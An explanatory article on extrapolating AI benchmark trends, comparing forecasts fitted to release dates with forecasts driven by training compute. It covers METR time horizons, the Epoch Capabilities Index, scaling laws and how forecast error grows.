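# Extrapolating AI benchmark trends: forecasts tied to compute and forecasts fitted to dates alone

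## What is being extrapolated, and what does it mean to tie a trend to a cause?

AI capability forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do at a future date. Most quantitative forecasts extend a line through past results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that many AI models attempt. Some forecasters plot these results against the models' release dates and assume that the trend will continue. Others plot them against an input they think causes the progress, then estimate how much of that input will be available in the coming years. This input is usually compute, the computing power used to build and run AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats trend extrapolation and compute-centric models as separate methods. In practice the two overlap,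 and both need a measure of capability to which forecasters can sensibly fit a line.

### Why raw scores make poor trend lines

A benchmark score has a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning. Neither pair of scores shows how far apart the two models are in capability.

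The floor can be above 0%, since random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, and the ceiling can be below 100%, because the answer key is wrong for some questions. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% across its three lower tiers, according to *Included benchmarks*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note, and some do so within months. Any one test therefore gives a forecaster only a short run of useful data, and extrapolating from that data can mislead. If the best score rises from 40% to 80% in a year, a straight line reaches an impossible 120% the year after. Two widely used scales avoid the problem, one by changing the unit and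 the other by combining many tests.

### The time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI capability in units of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human professionals take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run thirty times faster.

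METR first times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate, as it does for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI model then attempts every task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

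Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape running from near-certain success to near-certain failure. In the form that METR (2026) sets out, the probability of success p on a task of length t is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

METR estimates two numbers for each model. The slope β governs how sharply success falls off with length, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The formula is easier to grasp as odds. Rearranged, it becomes

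p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. It has even odds of completing a two-hour task. On a 30-minute task, h/t is 4, so the odds of success are four to one, a probability of 80%. On an eight-hour task, the odds are one to four, a probability of 20%. The same curve gives a horizon for any level of reliability. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes here. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in real data, compared with four times shorter in this example.

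A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human times are for a competent newcomer with little background on the project, such as a freelance contractor. A model's chance of success on an individual two-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

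A time horizon in hours has no upper limit, but a task suite can only measure it up to a certain length, so the metric delays saturation without preventing it. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Its November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

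### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI took the other route and kept the existing benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as chess sites give ratings to both players and puzzles. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

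Two models with ECIs of 140 and 150 should score 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope of 0.21. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, they should score 39% and 59%. The same ten-point difference in ECI produces a gap of 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Converting each score to the logarithm of its odds and dividing by the benchmark's slope recovers a gap of roughly ten in both cases.

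The formula also explains why raw benchmark scores rise unevenly. If capability rises by exactly ten ECI points a year, from 130 to 170, the expected scores on ARC-AGI are about 4%, 25%, 72%, 95% and 99%. The scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, even though capability improves at a constant rate.

Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities. It chooses the values of C, D and α that make the predicted scores best match the recorded ones. This works because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. If one model has taken an easy and a middling benchmark, and another has taken the middling one and a hard one, the shared benchmark links the two models. Ho and colleagues built the first version from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The current index draws on 59 benchmarks and reports figures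 for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest attainable score counts as one.

The scale is arbitrary, though. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and a ten-point gain has no everyday meaning. As Nguyen and Fithian describe the tradeoff, METR gets interpretable units by tying its scale to human time, something outside the tests, whereas Epoch gives up such units to combine many kinds of test.

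The scales broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). They used an early version of the ECI. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks it uses to calculate the ECI, so agreement between the two is now weaker evidence.

Neither calculation uses release dates or compute, so any regularity in how capability changes with time or compute comes from the data. This matters for forecasting because a steady trend would not be a finding if the scale had assumed steady growth.

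### One notation for two kinds of forecast

Write y for capability, meaning either the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, and t for the date. A time-only model is

y = a + bt.

The equation has a starting level a and a growth rate b, but no term for any cause of progress. Kwa and colleagues fitted it to the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line in the logarithm means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by b, or about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

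A driver-based model puts a measured input x between the date and the capability:

y = f(x), with x = x(t).

The forecaster must now estimate f, the link from the input to capability, and also forecast the input x. An equation that turns compute into capability can't produce a forecast for 2030 without a figure for compute in 2030.

In most such models, x is the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Training compute equals the number of chips times the useful speed of each chip times the running time. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

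The simplest link is a straight line, y = c + kx. If compute also grows at a steady exponential rate g, then x = x₀ + gt, and substitution gives

y = (c + kx₀) + (kg)t.

This is the time-only model again, with b = kg. As long as compute grows steadily, the two kinds of model give the same forecast, so a forecaster who extends the compute trend by date gains nothing by including compute. The forecasts differ only when the forecaster has reason to think that g will change.

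When y is the logarithm of the time horizon, k is an elasticity, the percentage change in the horizon for a 1% change in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 on their own capability scale and found that one unit on that scale corresponds to 3.69 units in the natural logarithm of the horizon. Multiplying the two gives a rough elasticity of 0.6, so ten times the training compute, with methods unchanged, would lengthen the horizon roughly fourfold. The estimate of k is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, with values from 0.12 to 0.20, so its second decimal place is unreliable.

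### From dates alone to a feedback loop

Methods do not stay unchanged, of course. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Ho and colleagues put it at around a sixfold saving each year, with very wide uncertainty. Effective compute combines the two sources of growth. It is training compute F multiplied by the gain A from better algorithms, so a developer who doubles training compute in a year of sixfold algorithmic progress has twelve times the effective compute. In the notation above,

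y = c + k(log F + log A).

A model of this form is usually less causal than it looks. F has a measured history and identifiable limits, but A is normally whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, and forecasters tend to extend it by date. That half of the model is then a time-only forecast. The half that responds to compute can still matter a good deal. Ho and colleagues put the overall trend at about 0.55 capability units a year, and estimate that algorithmic progress with training compute held fixed would deliver about 0.3. If compute stopped growing, a time-only forecast would still add 0.55 a year, when the estimate for algorithmic progress alone is about 0.3.

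Even 0.3 may be too generous in that case, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute. More ambitious models therefore explain A as well, making its growth depend on research labour and experiment compute. Once AI systems do part of the research, the labour term depends on y, creating a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this loop in connection with METR's 2026 investigation of the AI developer Anthropic, where progress had roughly doubled in speed. In such a model, capability can bend up or down from a straight line even though every elasticity stays fixed, with the direction depending on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

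Forecasts range from those fitted to dates alone, to those that use compute as an explanatory variable, to those that also model research feedback. Each step adds a mechanism that might help forecasters anticipate a change in the trend. It also adds parameters to estimate, often from a few dozen models, and inputs whose future values forecasters have to guess. Research labour is harder for outsiders to measure than compute, and companies publish less about it.

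### What "physically grounded" does and does not mean

People sometimes call driver-based forecasts physically grounded, which is a fair description of their input, compute. A training run needs chips, electricity and money, and a forecaster can look up factory plans, power contracts and budgets. Sarma and colleagues make the same point when they write that compute trends "follow from hardware economics".

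In a driver-based forecast of AI capability, only the input is a physical quantity. No law of physics fixes how many operations an eight-hour time horizon requires. The coefficient k, which links the input to capability, comes from a regression, just as b does, and it can change. Capability itself is also an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian contrast the time horizon with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, because transistors are physical objects that one can count, whereas a time horizon comes from a statistical model of passes and fails.

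### What has to stay the same

Every extrapolation assumes that something about the past will persist. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, meaning that the process behind the data keeps the same properties over time. Capability is not stationary, since it rises, but a time-only model assumes that its growth rate, b, is stationary and that the scatter around the line is stable. A driver-based model lets the growth rate vary and assumes instead that the elasticity, k, is stationary.

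A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, as opposed to one unusually good or bad model. AI may have had one in late 2024. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out that September. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

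Because b = kg, a break in the time-only trend can have different causes. If developers start to increase compute twice as fast, g and b both double, and the time-only model fails. The elasticity k is unchanged, so a driver-based model stays valid, and a forecaster who saw the chip orders could have predicted the change. If someone instead invents a better way to train models, capability jumps at a given level of compute, and a forecast based only on compute misses the jump, as does the time-only model. The arrival of reasoning models looks more like this second case. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year. They attribute the shortfall to reasoning models, which they class as an algorithmic improvement. Data on training compute would probably have given little warning of this change.

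The two kinds of forecast therefore go wrong in different ways. A time-only forecast has one main source of error, a wrong growth rate, and the error builds up with every year of the projection. For a driver-based forecast that starts from today's compute x₀, the error is approximately

k × (error in x) + (x − x₀) × (error in k).

The first term is the error from not knowing how much compute there will be, and the second is the error from not knowing how much compute will improve capability. Tying a trend to compute makes a forecast more reliable only if these two errors together are smaller than the error from assuming a constant growth rate. That depends on whether the elasticity has been steadier than the growth rate, and whether compute has been easier to predict than capability.

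## How does a forecast from dates alone work, and what must stay constant?

A time-only forecast uses only each model's release date and score. The calculation takes a few minutes. Most of the judgement is in choosing which models to include and how far back to begin, and METR's results show how much the forecast depends on those choices.

### From a table of models to a growth rate

Forecasters usually discard many of the models before fitting a trend. Developers sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so a line through every release would reflect the range of products on sale as well as progress. METR fits its trend only to models that set a new record when they came out. METR (2026) reports horizons for 33 models on its original task suite, 17 of which set records. This filter biases the points slightly upwards, because a model that scores too high by chance is more likely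 to set a record, and a better model that later scores too low by chance is excluded. If this bias stays about the same size from year to year, it raises the whole line without changing its slope.

The forecaster then takes the logarithm of each horizon. On METR's revised suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, which is about 6.5 doublings, or one every 4.9 months.

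A regression also uses the models in between. It fits the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. METR's regression for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, noticeably shorter than the two-point estimate. In y = a + bt, the growth rate b is the natural log of 2 (0.693) divided by the doubling time in years (0.359), or about 1.93 natural-log units a year.

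Fitting a straight line to logarithms assumes exponential growth. METR also tested linear growth, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a finite date. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that the exponential curve fitted much better than either alternative.

METR also considered a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off. It saw no sign of levelling off, and with data from only the early part of such a curve, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it doesn't rule one out.

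### METR's doubling time, 2025 to 2026

The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025 came from 11 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. They also gave a faster projection from the 2024–2025 trend alone, when the doubling time was about four months. In January 2026 METR revised its task suite and published doubling times for three starting dates, with confidence intervals for some of them:

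| Models released from | Original suite (170 tasks) | Revised suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not re-test the oldest models, so the revised figure for 2019 onwards uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

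The starting date affects the doubling time more here than the task suite does. On the original tasks, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by 44%. Switching to the revised tasks cuts it by about 20% for either of the later starting dates. This comparison doesn't show whether the new tasks changed what METR was measuring.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme estimates, and the correction changed its measurements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

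But 3.6 months is about 110 days, between January's figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024. Most of the apparent fall from seven months was therefore already visible in January if the line started at a later date. The November figure alone can't show whether the trend steepened again during 2026.

### The same method on many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues also fitted a line through record-setting models, and found a trend of 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizons, time horizons double about every four months at that rate, with a range of roughly 3.4 to 5 months.

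They then extended the line by three years, which added about 1.65 units and brought the score to around 4.4 by October 2028. Expressed as a time horizon, their forecast is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula converts 4.4 units into roughly 1,900 hours, which falls inside that interval only if a week is counted as 168 hours, including nights. METR's working month is 167 hours, so each of these weeks is about a month of human work. The central forecast is therefore for tasks that would take a person well over a year.

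Ho and colleagues call this a naive forecast, because it ignores what drives the trend.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Once a forecaster has a doubling time, the projection is one line of arithmetic:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and we want to forecast when a model will reach 167 hours. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings, which would take 24 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 12 months if it doubles every 3.6.

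An error in the starting point shifts the forecast by a fixed amount of time. If the true horizon today is eight hours, the forecast needs one more doubling, which adds seven months at the slower rate or 3.6 at the faster one. An error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target, so it matters most in long forecasts. Requiring 80% reliability also delays the forecast date. Horizons at that level are four to six times shorter, so reaching month-long tasks takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 14 to 18 months at the slower rate and seven to nine at the faster.

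The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the forecast by Kwa and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original suite. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 7.5 doublings, or 52 months at the slower rate, which gives mid-2029. Their 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their alternative projection, from the 2024–2025 trend, gives early 2027, so changing the fitting window moved the forecast to more than a year before the interval begins.

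In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a forecast she made in 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. At a historical rate of slightly under two doublings a year, that horizon would grow to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her forecast to 24 hours, but within weeks considered it much too conservative.

### What has to stay constant

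The causes of progress can change as much as they like, provided that their combined effect keeps the growth rate b constant.

Task length must also remain a good measure of difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that length is useful for this because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the individual steps. If the next generation of models fails mainly for another reason, such as poor judgement about what is worth doing, length will track difficulty less well and the trend may not continue at the same slope.

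How closely the tests resemble the training can also change over time. In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR researcher joelbkr suspects that this has happened since 2024. Test designers and AI developers both want tasks that a computer can check easily, so the tests may increasingly resemble the training. In that case, the measured gains are real but apply to a narrowing range of work, and a forecast for work in general should use a shallower slope.

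Even if b stays constant, capability itself may not be growing exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Going from one hour to two and from 100 hours to 200 are equal steps on METR's logarithmic chart, but nothing establishes that they are equal gains in ability. The forecast of a 167-hour horizon is unaffected, because it is a prediction about the measured quantity.

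### Whether shocks fade or persist

Real results scatter around any fitted line. Statisticians call each departure a shock, and a forecaster has to decide what happens to it afterwards. An ordinary regression on dates assumes that shocks fade:

y(t) = a + bt + e(t).

Here e(t) affects one observation only. If this year's model is unusually good, next year's forecast still comes from the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift, a series that grows by a constant average step plus a random shock that is never undone:

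y(t) = y(t−1) + b + n(t).

Now the forecast starts from the latest result, and this year's good luck raises every later year by the same amount.

AI data probably contain both temporary and lasting shocks. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which corresponds to a measurement error of about 0.37 natural-log units. Much of that error should not carry over to the next model, since METR tests each model afresh, although on many of the same tasks. But if a new training method arrives a year early, later models keep the gain because developers still know the method.

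Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how forecast errors grow when shocks persist. For a forecast τ years ahead, with a growth rate estimated from m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is

s²(τ + τ²/m),

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term, τ, is there because every future year brings a new shock that adds to the earlier ones. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which the forecaster repeats every year. More history shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched.

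For fading shocks, the usual regression formula applies. With seven yearly observations it gives

s²(1 + 1/7 + (τ + 3)²/28).

The 1 is the shock in the target year, which occurs once however distant that year is. The rest is uncertainty about the position and slope of the line. (The 3 is the number of years from the middle observation to the last, and 28 is the sum of the squared distances of the seven dates from the middle one.)

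Seven observations contain six yearly changes, so m is 6. Setting s at 0.5 in both formulas gives these standard errors, with the equivalent multiplying factor in brackets:

| Years ahead | Shocks fade | Shocks persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 (×1.9) | 0.54 (×1.7) |
| 3 | 0.78 (×2.2) | 1.06 (×2.9) |
| 5 | 0.93 (×2.5) | 1.51 (×4.5) |
| 10 | 1.34 (×3.8) | 2.58 (×13) |

For a central forecast of 100 hours in three years, one standard error either side gives a range of 46 to 218 hours if shocks fade and 35 to 289 hours if they persist. At one year, the range is narrower if shocks persist, because the forecast then follows a random walk, which starts from the latest observation and has had little time to move away from it.

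Both columns use s = 0.5 to make the formulas easy to compare, but s measures different things in the two models. It is the typical distance of a result from the line when shocks fade, and the typical distance of a yearly change from the average change when shocks persist. The same data therefore generally give two different values of s. For example, if shocks fade and results scatter around the line by 0.5, the yearly changes will vary by about 0.71, because each change contains the noise of two observations.

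The opposite mistake, using the regression formula when shocks persist, makes a forecast look too precise. If the true size of the shocks is 0.5, a line fitted to seven points will partly follow the random walk, so the typical scatter around the line will be only about 0.39. Putting 0.39 into the regression formula gives a three-year standard error of 0.60, or a factor of 1.8. The random-walk formula, with the correct s of 0.5, gives a factor of 2.9.

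Farmer and Lafond examined 53 technologies, from transistors to milk production. For each one, they repeatedly chose a past date and forecast later costs from the few years before it. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a regression on dates, especially over short periods. This supports persistent shocks as a starting assumption for AI, although a model's time horizon is very different from the price of a chemical. Formal tests are unlikely to settle soon whether shocks to AI trends persist. Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series much too short for the standard test, though many had 15 or 20 yearly points, and the time-horizon record covers fewer years.

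Their data also suggest that 0.5 may be too small a value of s for AI. Technologies that improved faster had noisier progress, with s roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly growth rate in natural logs. A seven-month doubling time is a growth rate of 1.19 a year, which would imply an s of about 0.9. That estimate extrapolates beyond the data, since the fastest-improving technology in the set, DNA sequencing, had a growth rate of 0.84 a year.

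### Why published bands are often too narrow

Error bands are often based on the scatter around a fitted line, and Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which such bands proved too narrow. Short records make the problem worse because s is itself an estimate. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. With six changes, this is 5/3, which raises the three-year standard error from 1.06 to 1.37 and the corresponding factor from 2.9 to 3.9. A 95% band, using the wider multiplier that so few data points require, would extend about 15-fold in each direction.

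Shocks can also be correlated from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that an unusually large improvement in one year tends to precede another. If half of each shock carries over into the following year's change, the three-year factor rises from 2.9 to about 3.6, before any correction for the short record.

Many published intervals leave out future shocks. METR gets its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing tasks and runs at random from its own results and refitting the trend each time. This measures how much the doubling time depends on the particular tasks and runs, but not whether the growth rate will last. METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, yet its estimate for models since 2024, on the same suite, is 89 days.

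The three-year forecast by Ho and colleagues seems to have the same limitation. The top of their interval, 30 weeks, is about 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the slope alone would produce a ratio of about 11.4, because 0.22 units a year over three years, multiplied by 3.69 to convert to log horizon, is 2.44. That leaves almost no room for shocks between now and 2028, or for a change in the slope.

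### The case for leaving causes out

A time-only model still has advantages. It has two parameters for the line and one for the noise, which is about as many as you can estimate from a dozen or so record-setting models. It doesn't need forecasts of chip production, budgets or research staff, so errors in those forecasts can't affect it. Anyone can also check it, because release dates are public and training compute often isn't.

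Overall progress can also stay steady while its sources change. On the figures from Ho and colleagues, better algorithms account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year, and growth in training compute accounts for the other 0.25 or so. If compute's contribution fell to 0.15 and that of algorithms rose to 0.4, the trend line would stay straight. A forecast from dates alone would then be right, while one that modelled compute correctly but assumed constant algorithmic progress would be too low. Such offsetting is plausible where developers compete to keep improving, because a company that finds one way of improving its models getting expensive has reason to spend more on another.

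Experience in other fields gives this argument some support. Farmer and Lafond found that long-run cost trends were consistent enough to forecast without any information about why each technology improved. Their series included clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that cost forecasts based on cumulative production, a measured driver, were only slightly better than forecasts from dates. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

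joelbkr argues for straight-line forecasts of AI from experience, saying that people who distrust them make their own implicit guesses, see the lines predict better, and eventually change their minds. joelbkr also assumes that different AI abilities improve at similar rates, doubling every three to seven months, even where their current levels are far apart. The essay offers this mostly as illustration, and the range is wide. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 35, and a three-month one by about 4,000.

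The offsetting argument is weakest when the causes of progress depend on the same thing, as training compute and better algorithms partly do. If chip supply stopped growing, progress from both could slow at the same time, with no sign of it in past dates and scores.

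## How does a forecast tied to compute work?

AI developers did much of the early work on the curve relating compute to capability, because a company about to pay for a very large training run wants to know in advance how capable the model will be.

### From compute to loss to benchmark scores

A language model trains by predicting the next fragment of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the fragment that actually comes next. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run. A simple one is

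loss = L₀ + B / F^α,

where F is training compute. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate B and α from small training runs. If α is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above L₀.

A low loss is not useful in itself, so developers need a second curve that relates loss to performance on tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposes one for the average error across a set of benchmarks:

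error = ε − m × exp(−γ × loss).

Here ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and m and γ are constants that researchers fit to the data. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error shrinks. To make a forecast, a developer puts the planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a version of this two-step method before training the largest Llama 3 model. Its researchers trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, and recorded how much probability each gave to the correct answers on a benchmark. They extended that trend to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times the largest of the small runs. They then converted probability into accuracy using an S-shaped curve, fitted to the small models and to models from the older Llama 2 family. On ARC Challenge, a set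 of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the forecast only slightly underestimated the finished model's score.

### How reliable the second curve is

Later work found that loss often fails to predict task performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in the 2024 study that had proposed the error formula. Only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped after a long flat stretch, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. The average across tasks was much smoother, presumably because some of these irregularities cancel out. This helps forecasters predict a broad index such as the ECI, but not a particular skill.

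The curves also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that trained models on some of the same text and tested them on some of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in the other.

One response is to leave out loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, related accuracy Q directly to compute:

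−log Q = M / F^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises its score to about 65%, and a hundred times to about 76%. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points. Their direct method also beat the two-step one, which they say compounds the errors from each step.

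*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) reports the opposite. Its two-step forecasts for two larger models were off by about four points on average, and its one-step forecasts by more than 30. The studies used different models and tasks, and the one-step forecasts in the 2024 paper started from model size and amount of training text instead of compute. These results don't show which method is better in general, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance reliably as a challenge.

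All of these methods work best when a developer changes the scale of training and little else. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability well as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Over several years, though, developers change their data, methods and the training that follows pretraining. Forecasters looking at the whole industry therefore usually relate capability directly to compute and add a separate term for better methods.

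### A model in which horizons grow in step with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a short model of this kind to ask what would happen to METR's trend if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the time horizon h depends only on effective compute (training compute F times the algorithmic gain A). With k again as the elasticity, this gives

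growth of h = k × (growth of F + growth of A).

The model also has to explain where better methods come from. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of research, and assume that the only input is experiment compute E, the compute that researchers use to try out ideas:

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1 − φ).

The left-hand side is the speed at which A increases. λ measures how much extra experiment compute helps, and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

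growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^φ.

More experiments raise the growth rate, and past progress lowers it, because the easier improvements have already gone. These two effects eventually balance. If A grows too fast, the bottom of the fraction outpaces the top and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate is steady only when φ times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E, so

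growth of A = (λ/φ) × growth of E.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment happens within months when compute is growing quickly, so they ignore the delay. They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute. F and E then grow at the same rate, g, and the result is

growth of h = k(1 + λ/φ) × g.

If k, λ and φ are constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that k was constant over that period and assume it will stay the same afterward. However, two steady trends can't by themselves show that one caused the other.

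They put k at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ. With those values, a company that quadruples its research compute every year doubles its time horizon about every seven months. If it only doubles its compute every year, compute grows at half the rate and the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

The model's most consequential assumption is that research labour does not limit progress. A company that added a million automated researchers but no chips would not find better algorithms any faster. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

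With human researchers added to the equation and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The small difference suggests that leaving out human labour matters little. This may not hold for AI labour, which could grow much faster than any company can hire people.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If k is constant and the training method stays the same, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, two families whose members differ mainly in scale. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

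They fitted 30 data points with a single slope but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The fit covered roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but the points levelled off somewhat at the top of that range.

One possible reason is that Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest had little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have produced the same loss. R² rose to 0.949, but some of the levelling off remained.

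This evidence is useful but limited. The 30 points come from far fewer than 30 AI models, because the same model appears once for each benchmark. The test also covers only the link from training compute to horizon, not whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the other half of the forecasting model. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that other forecasting models with a constant k would fit equally well.

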